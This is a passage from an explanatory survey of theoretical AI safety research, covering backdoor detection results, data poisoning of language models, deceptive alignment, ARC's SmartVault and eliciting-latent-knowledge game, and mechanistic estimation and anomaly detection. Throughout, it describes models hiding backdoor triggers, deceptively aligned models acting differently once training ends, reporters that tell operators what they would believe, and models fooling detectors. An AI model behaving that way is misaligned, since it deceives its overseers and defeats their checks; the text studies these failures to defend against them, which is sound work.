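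The original function in the proof is a pseudorandom function whose key only the attacker holds. The defender therefore cannot learn what the answer on the trigger should be, and obfuscation hides that the altered circuit treats one input specially. No one yet knows whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

Decision trees are a more encouraging case. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the different questions on the input's path through the tree. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and ε just under one in ten billion, a defender who wants to win 99 per cent of the time rejects the input if its path has 17 or more different questions.

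A tree without a backdoor rarely triggers this alarm. A leaf 17 questions deep receives at most one input in 131,072, and even 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1 per cent of inputs. A backdoored tree, however, almost always triggers it. The two trees give opposite answers on the trigger, so they must also disagree on every other input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. To keep that group below one in ten billion inputs, the two paths together must contain at least 34 questions. The original tree's path probably contains no more than 16, which leaves at least 18 for the backdoored tree's path.

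This defence runs the tree once and uses no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the tree arrives at its answer. Extending the idea to other programs will take some ingenuity. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on a single input. In the backdoored formula, every gate receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight on random data, so a defender looking for gates in unusual states would find none. An equivalent form of the formula has a part that is active on only two of the 2^*n* inputs, but a defender would first have to find that form.

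### Who chooses the network and the trigger

In the theorems so far, the attacker builds the network or at least supplies its random numbers. Many practical attacks only add bad examples to the training data, which gives the attacker less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels on such examples. If training on 10,000 labelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with 10,000 examples labelled by the same rule can repeat the training and get a working copy of the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples.

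Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of sixteen. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' copies reached 85 to 93 per cent. The other rule mixed all sixteen numbers using secret weights, and both sets of models stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

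However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and an auditor may have none. In a further experiment, Kaneko obtained them by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. This was enough to reconstruct triggers made of up to eight required phrases, but it mostly failed with ten. The search also started from the exact reply that the backdoor produces, which an auditor looking for unspecified misbehaviour wouldn't know.

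| Result | Who picks the network | Who picks the trigger | What the defender sees | Outcome for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Adversary, with any training method | Adversary | Answers to queries | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Adversary, with one hidden layer and random first weights | Adversary | Weights and training data | Cannot detect the backdoor |
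| Kalavasis and colleagues | Adversary, with any training method followed by obfuscation | Adversary | Obfuscated weights | Cannot detect the backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Adversary, with a fixed random first layer | Adversary | Weights | Cannot reliably detect the backdoor, even with unlimited time |
| Christiano and colleagues, unlimited time | Adversary, from any class | Chance | Full description, one input, random samples | Wins if ε is far below 1/*d* |
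| Christiano and colleagues, circuits in polynomial time | Adversary | Chance | Full description, one input, random samples | Cannot beat guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues, decision trees | Adversary, with all inputs equally likely | Chance | Full description and one input | Wins by counting questions |
| Kaneko | Training, on labels from the adversary | Adversary, by choosing the rule | Weights and labelled triggers | Can reconstruct any rule that training installs |

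These results cannot all be ordered by difficulty. In the ARC game, the attacker chooses the distribution of inputs, which makes defence harder, but the trigger is chosen at random, which makes it easier. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a game in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker picks the inputs, and concludes that the two definitions cannot be ranked. A defender who cannot detect a backdoor can sometimes still remove it, as in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

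### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of an analogy with deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a fully cooperative model to the original function and a deceptively aligned model to the backdoored function. The trigger is an input with clues that training is over. The two models behave almost identically during training.

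The analogy seems at first to favour the defender. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, so for a network with a trillion weights, the proven guarantee beats guessing only if the two models differ on fewer than about one input in 30 trillion. ARC thinks it reasonable to assume that they differ this rarely. If they differed more often, and the training set grew in proportion to the network, the bad behaviour would show up in training and be removed.

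The analogy is weakest for the attacker. A deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training, with no outsider trying to hide anything, so treating the training process as an adversary is a worst-case assumption. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in the impossibility proof, but points out that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to humans. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but leaves open how hard it would be to catch a deceptively aligned model.

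In the circuit theorem, a defender who had the attacker's key could easily spot the trigger. In deceptive alignment, nobody holds such a key, and the developer can observe the whole of training. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, suggests looking at the training data and at the model as it learns. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights cannot do this.

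The random trigger is the most serious mismatch, because the positive results depend on it. A deceptively aligned model would gain nothing from a trigger drawn at random. ARC expects the trigger to depend on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training. Presumably the trigger would have to coincide with a real opportunity to act, which might help a defender who can guess what such opportunities look like. But the voting defence loses its justification. It trains fresh models and assumes they will answer as the original would, but the process that made the original deceptive could make them deceptive too. They might then all misbehave on the same input, and the vote would not detect it.

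A mechanistic defence could avoid this problem if it recognised the computation a model uses to detect that training is over. The main example so far is for decision trees, which are very different from language models. ARC has proposed changes to the game that would bring it closer to the real concern. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would give the defender a record of the attacker's computation, to represent what a developer can learn by watching training.

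## Searching for methods that work in the worst case

Before ARC's researchers studied backdoors, they played a less formal game in which a builder proposes a way to train a model and a breaker tries to describe a plausible case where it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied this game to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. Most proposals for preventing models from deceiving their operators depend on what networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. Paul Christiano wanted a method that would work regardless of either.

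### Plausible stories and hard inputs

In theoretical computer science, the worst case for an algorithm is a particular input, such as a road map on which a route-finding program runs slowly. Christiano uses the phrase for any plausible story in which a training method produces a model that deliberately deceives its operators, or in which the method costs far more than ordinary training. He concedes that the difference is real and will put off traditional theorists. Unlike a road map, a future in which an AI system goes wrong cannot be fully specified.

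He thinks the difference is usually one of degree. Theorists also start from vague hard cases, such as two dense clusters of towns with only two roads between them, and rarely draw the whole map before concluding that an algorithm fails on it. Early cryptographers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned these stories into precise definitions.

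His standard excludes some cases that a hardness theorem includes. A theorem can use a network built to encode a logic puzzle, but under his standard that network counts against a training method only if training could plausibly produce something like it. The standard is still very strict, because one plausible story of how a method fails is enough to reject it, even if the story is unlikely.

This kind of pessimism can make sense even when there is no adversary. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that cryptographers assume someone reads every message because a method that works under this assumption will also work in easier conditions, including when no one is listening.

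### The SmartVault

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which an AI system operates because they are too complicated for the owner. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted video would be rated highly.

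Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect. The predictor could get that video right only if its calculations somehow took the tampering into account, so the information the owner needs is already inside the network. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly.

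The owner could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, since a capable enough planner might find a way around all the cameras. They also think it is dangerous if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Two rounds of the game

The builder starts with the obvious strategy of training the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI system operates the vault during this training, so its plans are simple and any tampering is easy to see. The builder hopes that the reporter will then answer harder questions honestly, because the most natural way to answer may be to look up what the predictor has already computed.

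The breaker now has to describe a case where this fails. Suppose the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams that show how the probability of each variable depends on others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The builder wants what Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, a reporter that searches the points for the diamond and gives its location in the person's terms. The breaker describes another reporter, the human simulator, which takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

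The table shows how the two might answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Situation | Predicted video | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody touches the diamond | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief walks out with it | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | Photograph of a diamond | No | No | No |
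| Later: a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, unseen | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | **No** | **Yes** |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so the training data cannot favour the direct translator. If people mislabel even one example, the data favour the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Nobody knows which reporter would result from training, but under the rules of the game the builder must show that it would not be the human simulator.

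In the next round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will answer that the diamond is safe, and training will penalise it. The direct translator will give the right answer if the predictor has detected the trick.

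The breaker therefore needs a better human simulator. Humans could still understand the operator's trick, so a reporter could find it by reasoning from human knowledge more thoroughly than the observer did, for instance by checking all 100 weaknesses. Drawing every conclusion that follows from human knowledge is computationally intractable, so the breaker instead describes a reporter that draws the best conclusions it can with the computation available. In training, this reporter gives wrong answers only when the predictor has also failed to detect the trick, and in those cases the direct translator is wrong too.

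After training, the system might find a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors that no human knows about. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the improved simulator would detect nothing that a human would recognize as suspicious and would report that the diamond was safe.

Auditors who try to read a model's activations directly have a similar problem. They might find a neuron that is active whenever the diamond is in the room, but it could instead track whether a person would *think* the diamond is there. In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, and a tool that searches for such a function may construct the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore see interpretability and training a reporter as closely related. They also expect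 a solution to ELK to help with deceptive alignment, because both problems require favouring an honest model over another that does equally well in training.

### The limit on cost

The builder next proposes that AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned, so that human labels can cover the transistor trick as well. The breaker replies that the teaching could take much more computation than training the predictor did. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

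This reply works because a solution has to be competitive. It can use only slightly more computation than training the same system without safeguards, and the finished model must run about as fast and do its original job about as well. Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to build the unsafe version. If honest reporting were very expensive, some developers would probably do without it.

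Hardness theorems are relevant to the game because the builder's computation is limited. A builder with unlimited computation could use exhaustive search. The limit is also much tighter than polynomial time. The builder loses if a method needs far more computation than training did, even when no hardness theorem applies.

Builders can also use hardness. One strategy penalises reporters for the computation they use, because a human simulator has to reason through a model of everything a person knows to answer a single question, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. The breaker answers that the predictor's net may be so large that translating from it takes more computation than simulating a person, at least if the training questions are easy to answer from human knowledge. The builder therefore wants training questions that are very hard to answer from human knowledge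 but easy to answer from the predictor's calculations. Encrypted messages would not help, because both reporters would fail on them. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones, and leave open whether a clever enough set of questions would overcome it.

Another strategy is to compare the reporter's answers across many situations chosen at random. A dishonest reporter then has to keep its answers consistent without knowing which other situations people will check. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions two provers separately. With two provers who cannot communicate, honesty is the best policy for many more problems than with one, because they generally cannot coordinate a consistent lie even in exponential time. The comparison suggests that the strategy could work but doesn't settle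 the matter, because the human checks may be predictable enough for a reporter to satisfy them with little computation while still giving false answers.

### Reasons for aiming so high

The main reason Christiano and colleagues give for this search is that methods that work now may stop working as models improve. A method that relies on people catching a model's mistakes could fail soon after the model becomes better than people at the task, perhaps with little warning. Hilton of ARC points out that techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, are good at improving average performance in familiar conditions but give no good guarantees about the worst case. This argument is strongest if capabilities advance faster than researchers can test new safeguards. It is much weaker for the bank's loan model, which will not become too capable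 for its auditors to check.

The approach also has practical advantages. Researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one experimentally, and they can study failures that today's models are too weak to show. It is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it would usually behave. If a method that always works exists, aiming for it greatly narrows the search.

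Christiano thinks the search would be useful even if it failed, because it might identify a simple case in which every method fails. Researchers would then know what they must assume about real networks for any method to work. He compares this to the question of whether P equals NP, where theorists have at least learned a good deal about why an answer is hard to prove. Strategies that fail in some extreme case may still work in practice, and experimenters can use the known failures to decide what to look for.

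### Objections and replies

Many people find the models in these stories unrealistic, since a trained network is unlikely to reason with one large, tidy Bayes net. Christiano agrees, but he expects capable networks to do something similar at least some of the time. He also says he has seen no method that works *because* a model is complicated. As a model gets larger and messier, it is more likely that some part of it is easy to understand, but less likely that all of it is. If a method passed the simple tests, he would move on to messier ones and eventually to experiments.

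This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails in simple cases, but a weaker reason to abandon it, since the failure may appear only in models far larger than any that exist. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work on realistic networks with up to a trillion. An auditor could use such a method for years.

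*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that if a misaligned model is looking for a way past its overseers, closing only some of the gaps achieves little, because the model can use the ones that remain. Training, however, is not aimed at producing a dangerous model. If dangerous models that could pass training exist but are very rare, a developer will probably never create one, so it matters how rare they are. Christiano deliberately ignores this frequency in his method. The post defends that choice when the aim is a general solution, as long as nobody has shown that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible.

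The stories are also imprecise. A breaker could always say that the builder overlooked some circumstance in which the model behaves badly, and this would defeat every method. Christiano therefore requires the breaker to say what the model has learned, why training would favour it and why it leads to harm, and to add detail when asked. In a story about ELK, the model must also understand the question, give a clearly wrong answer and know that the answer is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake would clearly count as theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years would not.

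These conditions rule out the least thought-out stories. But Christiano admits that he can fill in only so many details before he has to decide whether a story is plausible, so two careful researchers could disagree about who has won a round much more easily than about whether a proof is correct.

Others doubt that any method could meet the standard, since every training method presumably fails under some conditions. Christiano replies that if a program he wrote is searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake, like a programmer who leaves a serious security hole. His critics answer that people normally produce insecure software, and that nobody can yet describe a training method that avoids the mistake. Christiano acknowledges that his optimism rests largely on intuition. This intuition may justify looking for a solution, but it is weak evidence that one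 exists.

### Hardness theorems in the game

A breaker usually has to find a fault in each strategy, or at best in a family of similar ones. A hardness theorem could rule out every competitive strategy at once by showing that no efficient reporter or detector exists for some class of cases. For example, the breaker could cite the theorem about Boolean circuits in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* and suppose that training produces an obfuscated circuit like those used in the theorem's proof. The theorem would show that this case is hard, but the breaker would still have to argue that the case is plausible, which ARC doubts.

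Christiano uses a test for prime numbers to illustrate what a more natural hard case might look like. To test a number *n*, one picks a smaller number *a* at random, raises it to the power *n*, divides by *n* and checks whether the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass every time. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1, or 560.

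In this analogy, passing the test corresponds to a video that shows the diamond in place, a prime to a diamond that is really there, and a Carmichael number to tampering that only makes it look that way. If a network had learned this test and no efficient method could tell primes from Carmichael numbers, no choice of training data or penalties would produce an honest reporter, because no efficient reporter could tell a real diamond from tampering. Interpretability wouldn't help either, because an auditor might understand every step of the test and still be unable to say why a particular number had passed.

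Better tests separate primes from Carmichael numbers efficiently. When Christiano proposed the example, in every case he knew of where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result, a known efficient method could tell which was responsible. He considered this only weak evidence that there are no exceptions, partly because nobody had defined "different mechanisms" precisely.

A builder can reject a case that contradicts itself or something known about the world. In one of Christiano's early stories, an AI system made predictions by simulating the world at the level of atoms, including the computer it was running on. No computer can run a detailed simulation that includes itself, so he dropped that version but kept a similar one with a less detailed model. The builder can also object that the breaker's bad reporter would need an intractable amount of computation, so the breaker in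 the second round could not use a reporter that draws every possible conclusion from human knowledge.

If a test case leaves out an important feature of real learning, the builder can demand a version that includes it. This is the natural reply to many of the theorems about explanation and backdoors, whose hard networks encode arbitrary formulas or depend on an adversary's secret key. The builder can ask how gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, would arrive at such a network. But evidence that hard networks are rare is not enough for the builder to win, because the breaker needs only one plausible example. When no strategy works in a story, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world that rules the story out, and any method he then finds is only as reliable as that assumption.

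Hardness also makes it less clear what a model knows. Under the rules of ELK, the breaker must show that the model knows its answer is wrong. If no efficient calculation on the predictor's activations could reveal whether someone had tampered with the camera, the builder could argue that the predictor does not know, so the case falls outside the problem. Christiano is reluctant to allow this. Without a precise definition of knowledge, people could use the same argument to excuse almost any awkward failure, and the search program could still choose the plan that loses the diamond.

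## Heuristic explanations as a response to hardness

If NP and coNP differ, some harmless networks have no short proof that they are harmless. ARC has stopped looking for such proofs for large networks and now looks for heuristic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour well enough to support numerical estimates but may turn out to be wrong.

### Why ARC gave up on proofs

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) starts from an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers and wrote proofs of how accurate it must be. One proof checks every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time. At the other extreme, a trivial proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. Among the proofs in between, those that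 used more knowledge of the network's inner workings gave better bounds for their length.

This suggests that understanding a network helps in proving things about it. But the shorter proofs also gave looser bounds, and ARC expects this to get much worse in large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact. Suppose 1,000 parts each add an error of up to 0.01, positive or negative. A proof must allow for the case where all the errors have the same sign and add up to 10. If the signs are unrelated, the total will usually be around 0.3.

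To use the smaller figure in a proof, one would have to show that the errors are unrelated, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, though mathematicians widely believe it. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes a lack of structure by default, so one estimates the share of zeros in π at one tenth and changes this estimate only if someone points out a pattern. Gabriel Wu took this approach to the transformer that picks the largest number. He estimated the error terms instead of bounding them, and came much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs did.

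A heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee of accuracy. A bank's auditor can use one to estimate how often a model is likely to approve a bad loan, given the structure the auditor has found in the model so far. If the auditor has missed something important, the true rate could be far higher.

### A small estimate

An auditor might want to know the average output of a single unit that computes ReLU(3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

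One way is for the auditor to work it out from the weights, without running the unit. The sum 3x + 4y is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU replaces the negative half of this bell curve with zeros. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, this makes the average *s*/√(2π), or about 0.399*s*. The answer is therefore 5 × 0.399, or about 1.99.

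The other way is to run the unit on random inputs and average the outputs. The output has a variance of 25/2 − 1.99², or about 8.5, so its standard deviation is about 2.9. With 100 samples, the standard error is 2.9/√100, or about 0.29. To reduce it to 0.01, the auditor would need about 85,000 samples.

The first calculation relies on x and y being independent. If they are always equal, the unit computes ReLU(7x), and the average is 2.79. If y is always −x, the average is 0.40. Someone who assumes independence by default will get 1.99 in all three cases until they learn how x and y are related. ARC calls this kind of information "advice".

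ARC calls an estimate derived from a network's weights *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with *n*-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^*n*, because it would still assume an average of 0 on the inputs it hasn't checked.

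If the network does always output 1, this estimate is terrible. ARC replies that there must then be a reason why it does, and that the estimator will give the right answer once it receives that reason as advice. The rule makes more sense for a deceptively aligned model, where sampling would give a confident but wrong answer.

### Measuring an explanation

ARC measures how much an explanation explains with *surprise accounting*, which adds the number of lucky facts the explanation relies on to how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation, both measured in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has 8 inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations.

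| What the explanation notes | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the circuit's 256 "true" outputs is as surprising as a coin toss landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three times in four, so noticing that the last gate is an OR makes each output less surprising. The full pattern is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the OR of both is too.

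In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but in other cases it may not be. If a circuit scrambled its inputs as thoroughly as a good cryptographic function, the best explanation might be to treat its outputs as random.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise claim about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

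Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. It has property P if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit *C* and a string of advice, such that:

- for every *C* with property P, V accepts some advice whose length is polynomial in the size of *C*;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

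Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If *n* = 10, the circuit has 30 input bits, and 2^20 (1,048,576) of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none, as P requires, is about e^−1024, or one in 10^445.

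Some circuits have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so one sentence is enough to explain why it has the property. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a reasonably short string can describe to V.

ARC tried simpler versions first. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. But V wouldn't need advice, because it could run the circuit on a few random inputs. Also, under some natural ways of generating random circuits, most of them have a constant output. Sampling doesn't help with property P, because a tester can't distinguish a circuit with 1,024 exceptions among a million inputs from one with none until it happens to find an exception, and exceptions become exponentially rarer as *n* grows.

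### Why 99 per cent is different from 100

Checking property P is coNP-hard. Given any circuit D with *n* input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of *n* bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when no x makes D output 1, so an efficient way to check property P would also solve satisfiability efficiently.

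If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, whatever the advice, then any advice it accepted would be a proof that the circuit has P. Every circuit with P would then have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP, which theorists doubt.

The 99 per cent version allows V to accept bad advice for up to one random circuit in a hundred, so acceptance is evidence for the property but doesn't prove it. As far as anyone knows, such a V could exist even if NP and coNP differ.

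ARC gives an example in which mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n*. The expected number of outputs ending in *n* zeros is then one for each setting of the first block, and about 37 per cent of these circuits have none by chance. V must accept all of these. Nothing about their structure distinguishes them from the other circuits, so V will presumably accept the others too.

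A dishonest supplier could exploit these mistakes by looking for a circuit that V wrongly accepts. The conjecture is also only that good advice exists, and finding it could be intractable. For example, suppose a circuit was produced by obfuscating a program, which hides how the program works. The original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it would be excellent advice, since V could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results, but nobody could efficiently recover them from the finished circuit.

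ARC says it might lose faith in its research direction if the conjecture proved false. The evidence for the conjecture so far is mostly the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

### Random neural networks as a test case

Reversible circuits differ greatly from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Using a standard approximation for very wide networks, they found that this requires the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, to be nonlinear and to average zero when its input is standard normal.

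The S-shaped function tanh passes this test. ReLU fails because its average is 0.399, as in the estimate above. In a deep random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting 0.399 from every unit's output fixes this.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs. The coincidence is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all *n* outputs negative. As stated, however, this property isn't rare enough. There are 2^*n* possible inputs, and each has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of making every output negative, so a network has one such input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have none. V could not accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Requiring only the first half of the outputs to be negative would make the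 coincidence rare.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They note that their networks resemble random functions less closely than reversible circuits do, except perhaps when the networks are exponentially wide.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does for the same amount of computation. The *matching sampling principle* is its conjecture that this is always possible with the right advice. For every network architecture, there should be a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be advice roughly no longer than the weights themselves. For any number of samples *N*, the estimator should then meet two conditions:

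- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on *N* random inputs.
- Its average squared error is no larger than the error from averaging *N* random outputs.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context and a remainder. The advice is fixed first, then a context is chosen at random, and the estimator has to give the average output for that context. For the loan model, the context might be the applicant's occupation and the size of the loan. There are far too many contexts for the advice to list the answer for each one.

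ARC gives an example of how advice could beat sampling. A circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, and it takes about 10,000 samples to tell this apart from 50 per cent. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator given this fact as advice can run through all 1,024 settings of those bits and get the exact answer.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks may have little structure to exploit. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The advantage would be greatest for very rare outputs, which would almost never appear in a sample.

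### The result for wide random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this goal for multilayer networks with random weights, normally distributed inputs, and the same number of units, *n*, in every layer.

The method extends the calculation for ReLU(3x + 4y) to many layers. After the first layer, the values are no longer normally distributed, because the ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore describe each layer with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes more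 time but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

A single run of such a network takes about *n*² steps, so sampling *N* inputs takes about *N* × *n*². Wu and colleagues prove that their method can reach the same accuracy in about *N* × *n* steps if the required accuracy is high and the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper.

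ARC has matched sampling on other random problems too. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) includes a method for estimating how many solutions a random 3SAT formula has. This doesn't conflict with the hardness of 3SAT, because the method only has to give good estimates for typical formulas.

The guarantee for neural networks has the same limit. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network, but the theorem concerns its error averaged over random weights, which describe a network before any training. Almost no random setting of the weights would produce a competent loan model or a network with a backdoor, so the estimator could be badly wrong about every network of either kind without much effect on the average.

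In one experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training moves the weights away from random ones. They leave trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems, and think that both will probably require information about how the weights were produced.

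### Recording structure during training

*Competing with sampling* also gives a "train and explain" version of the principle. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that tracks its run, takes about as long, and produces the advice. If it takes exactly as long, the total computation doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, but it is well above the overhead allowed in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

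*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, presents monitoring training as the answer to obfuscation. If someone has obfuscated a network's weights, no efficient analysis of the finished weights can recover how the network works. But the structure entered the weights during training, so ARC wants to record each piece as it appears and pass the record to the estimator as advice. Developers could then estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe and train it to lower that estimate.

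The researcher also describes this as turning worst-case instances into average-case ones. The circuit that always outputs "true" shows what this could mean. It is extremely unusual among random arrangements of gates, and an estimator designed for random circuits would get it wrong. But its designer chose the top half at random and then added a negated copy, and the circuit is typical of those made that way. An estimator that is given this construction has to deal only with the random half.

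A trained network would need a much more complicated recipe. In principle, the rules of the game, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully describe AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. But an estimator would have to repeat the training run to use that description. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests that advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC doesn't yet know whether an explaining algorithm could find such programs as quickly as training creates the network's structure.

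An outside auditor who did not watch the training would have to get the advice from the supplier, and may be unable to check it, because ARC does not require advice to be verifiable. For example, a training algorithm might try many random settings and keep an extremely unusual one. The explaining algorithm can report this but has no short proof of it. ARC considered a version with verifiable advice, but it multiplies the estimator's running time by the size of the weights, which would make it useless in practice for a network with a trillion weights.

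### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Estimating how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a way to recognise one. ARC imagines building a detector from other AI systems, but a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool it. In the SmartVault example, the detector would look at the camera's video, so it would miss a thief who had tampered with the camera. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm would not reveal this failure.

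ARC's proposed remedy is *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Developers would first find an explanation of why the model's outputs normally look good, then check whether it also applies to each new output that looks good. Normally, the video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If it shows a diamond because the camera was tampered with, the usual explanation doesn't apply and the system would flag the case, even if no human could have spotted the tampering.

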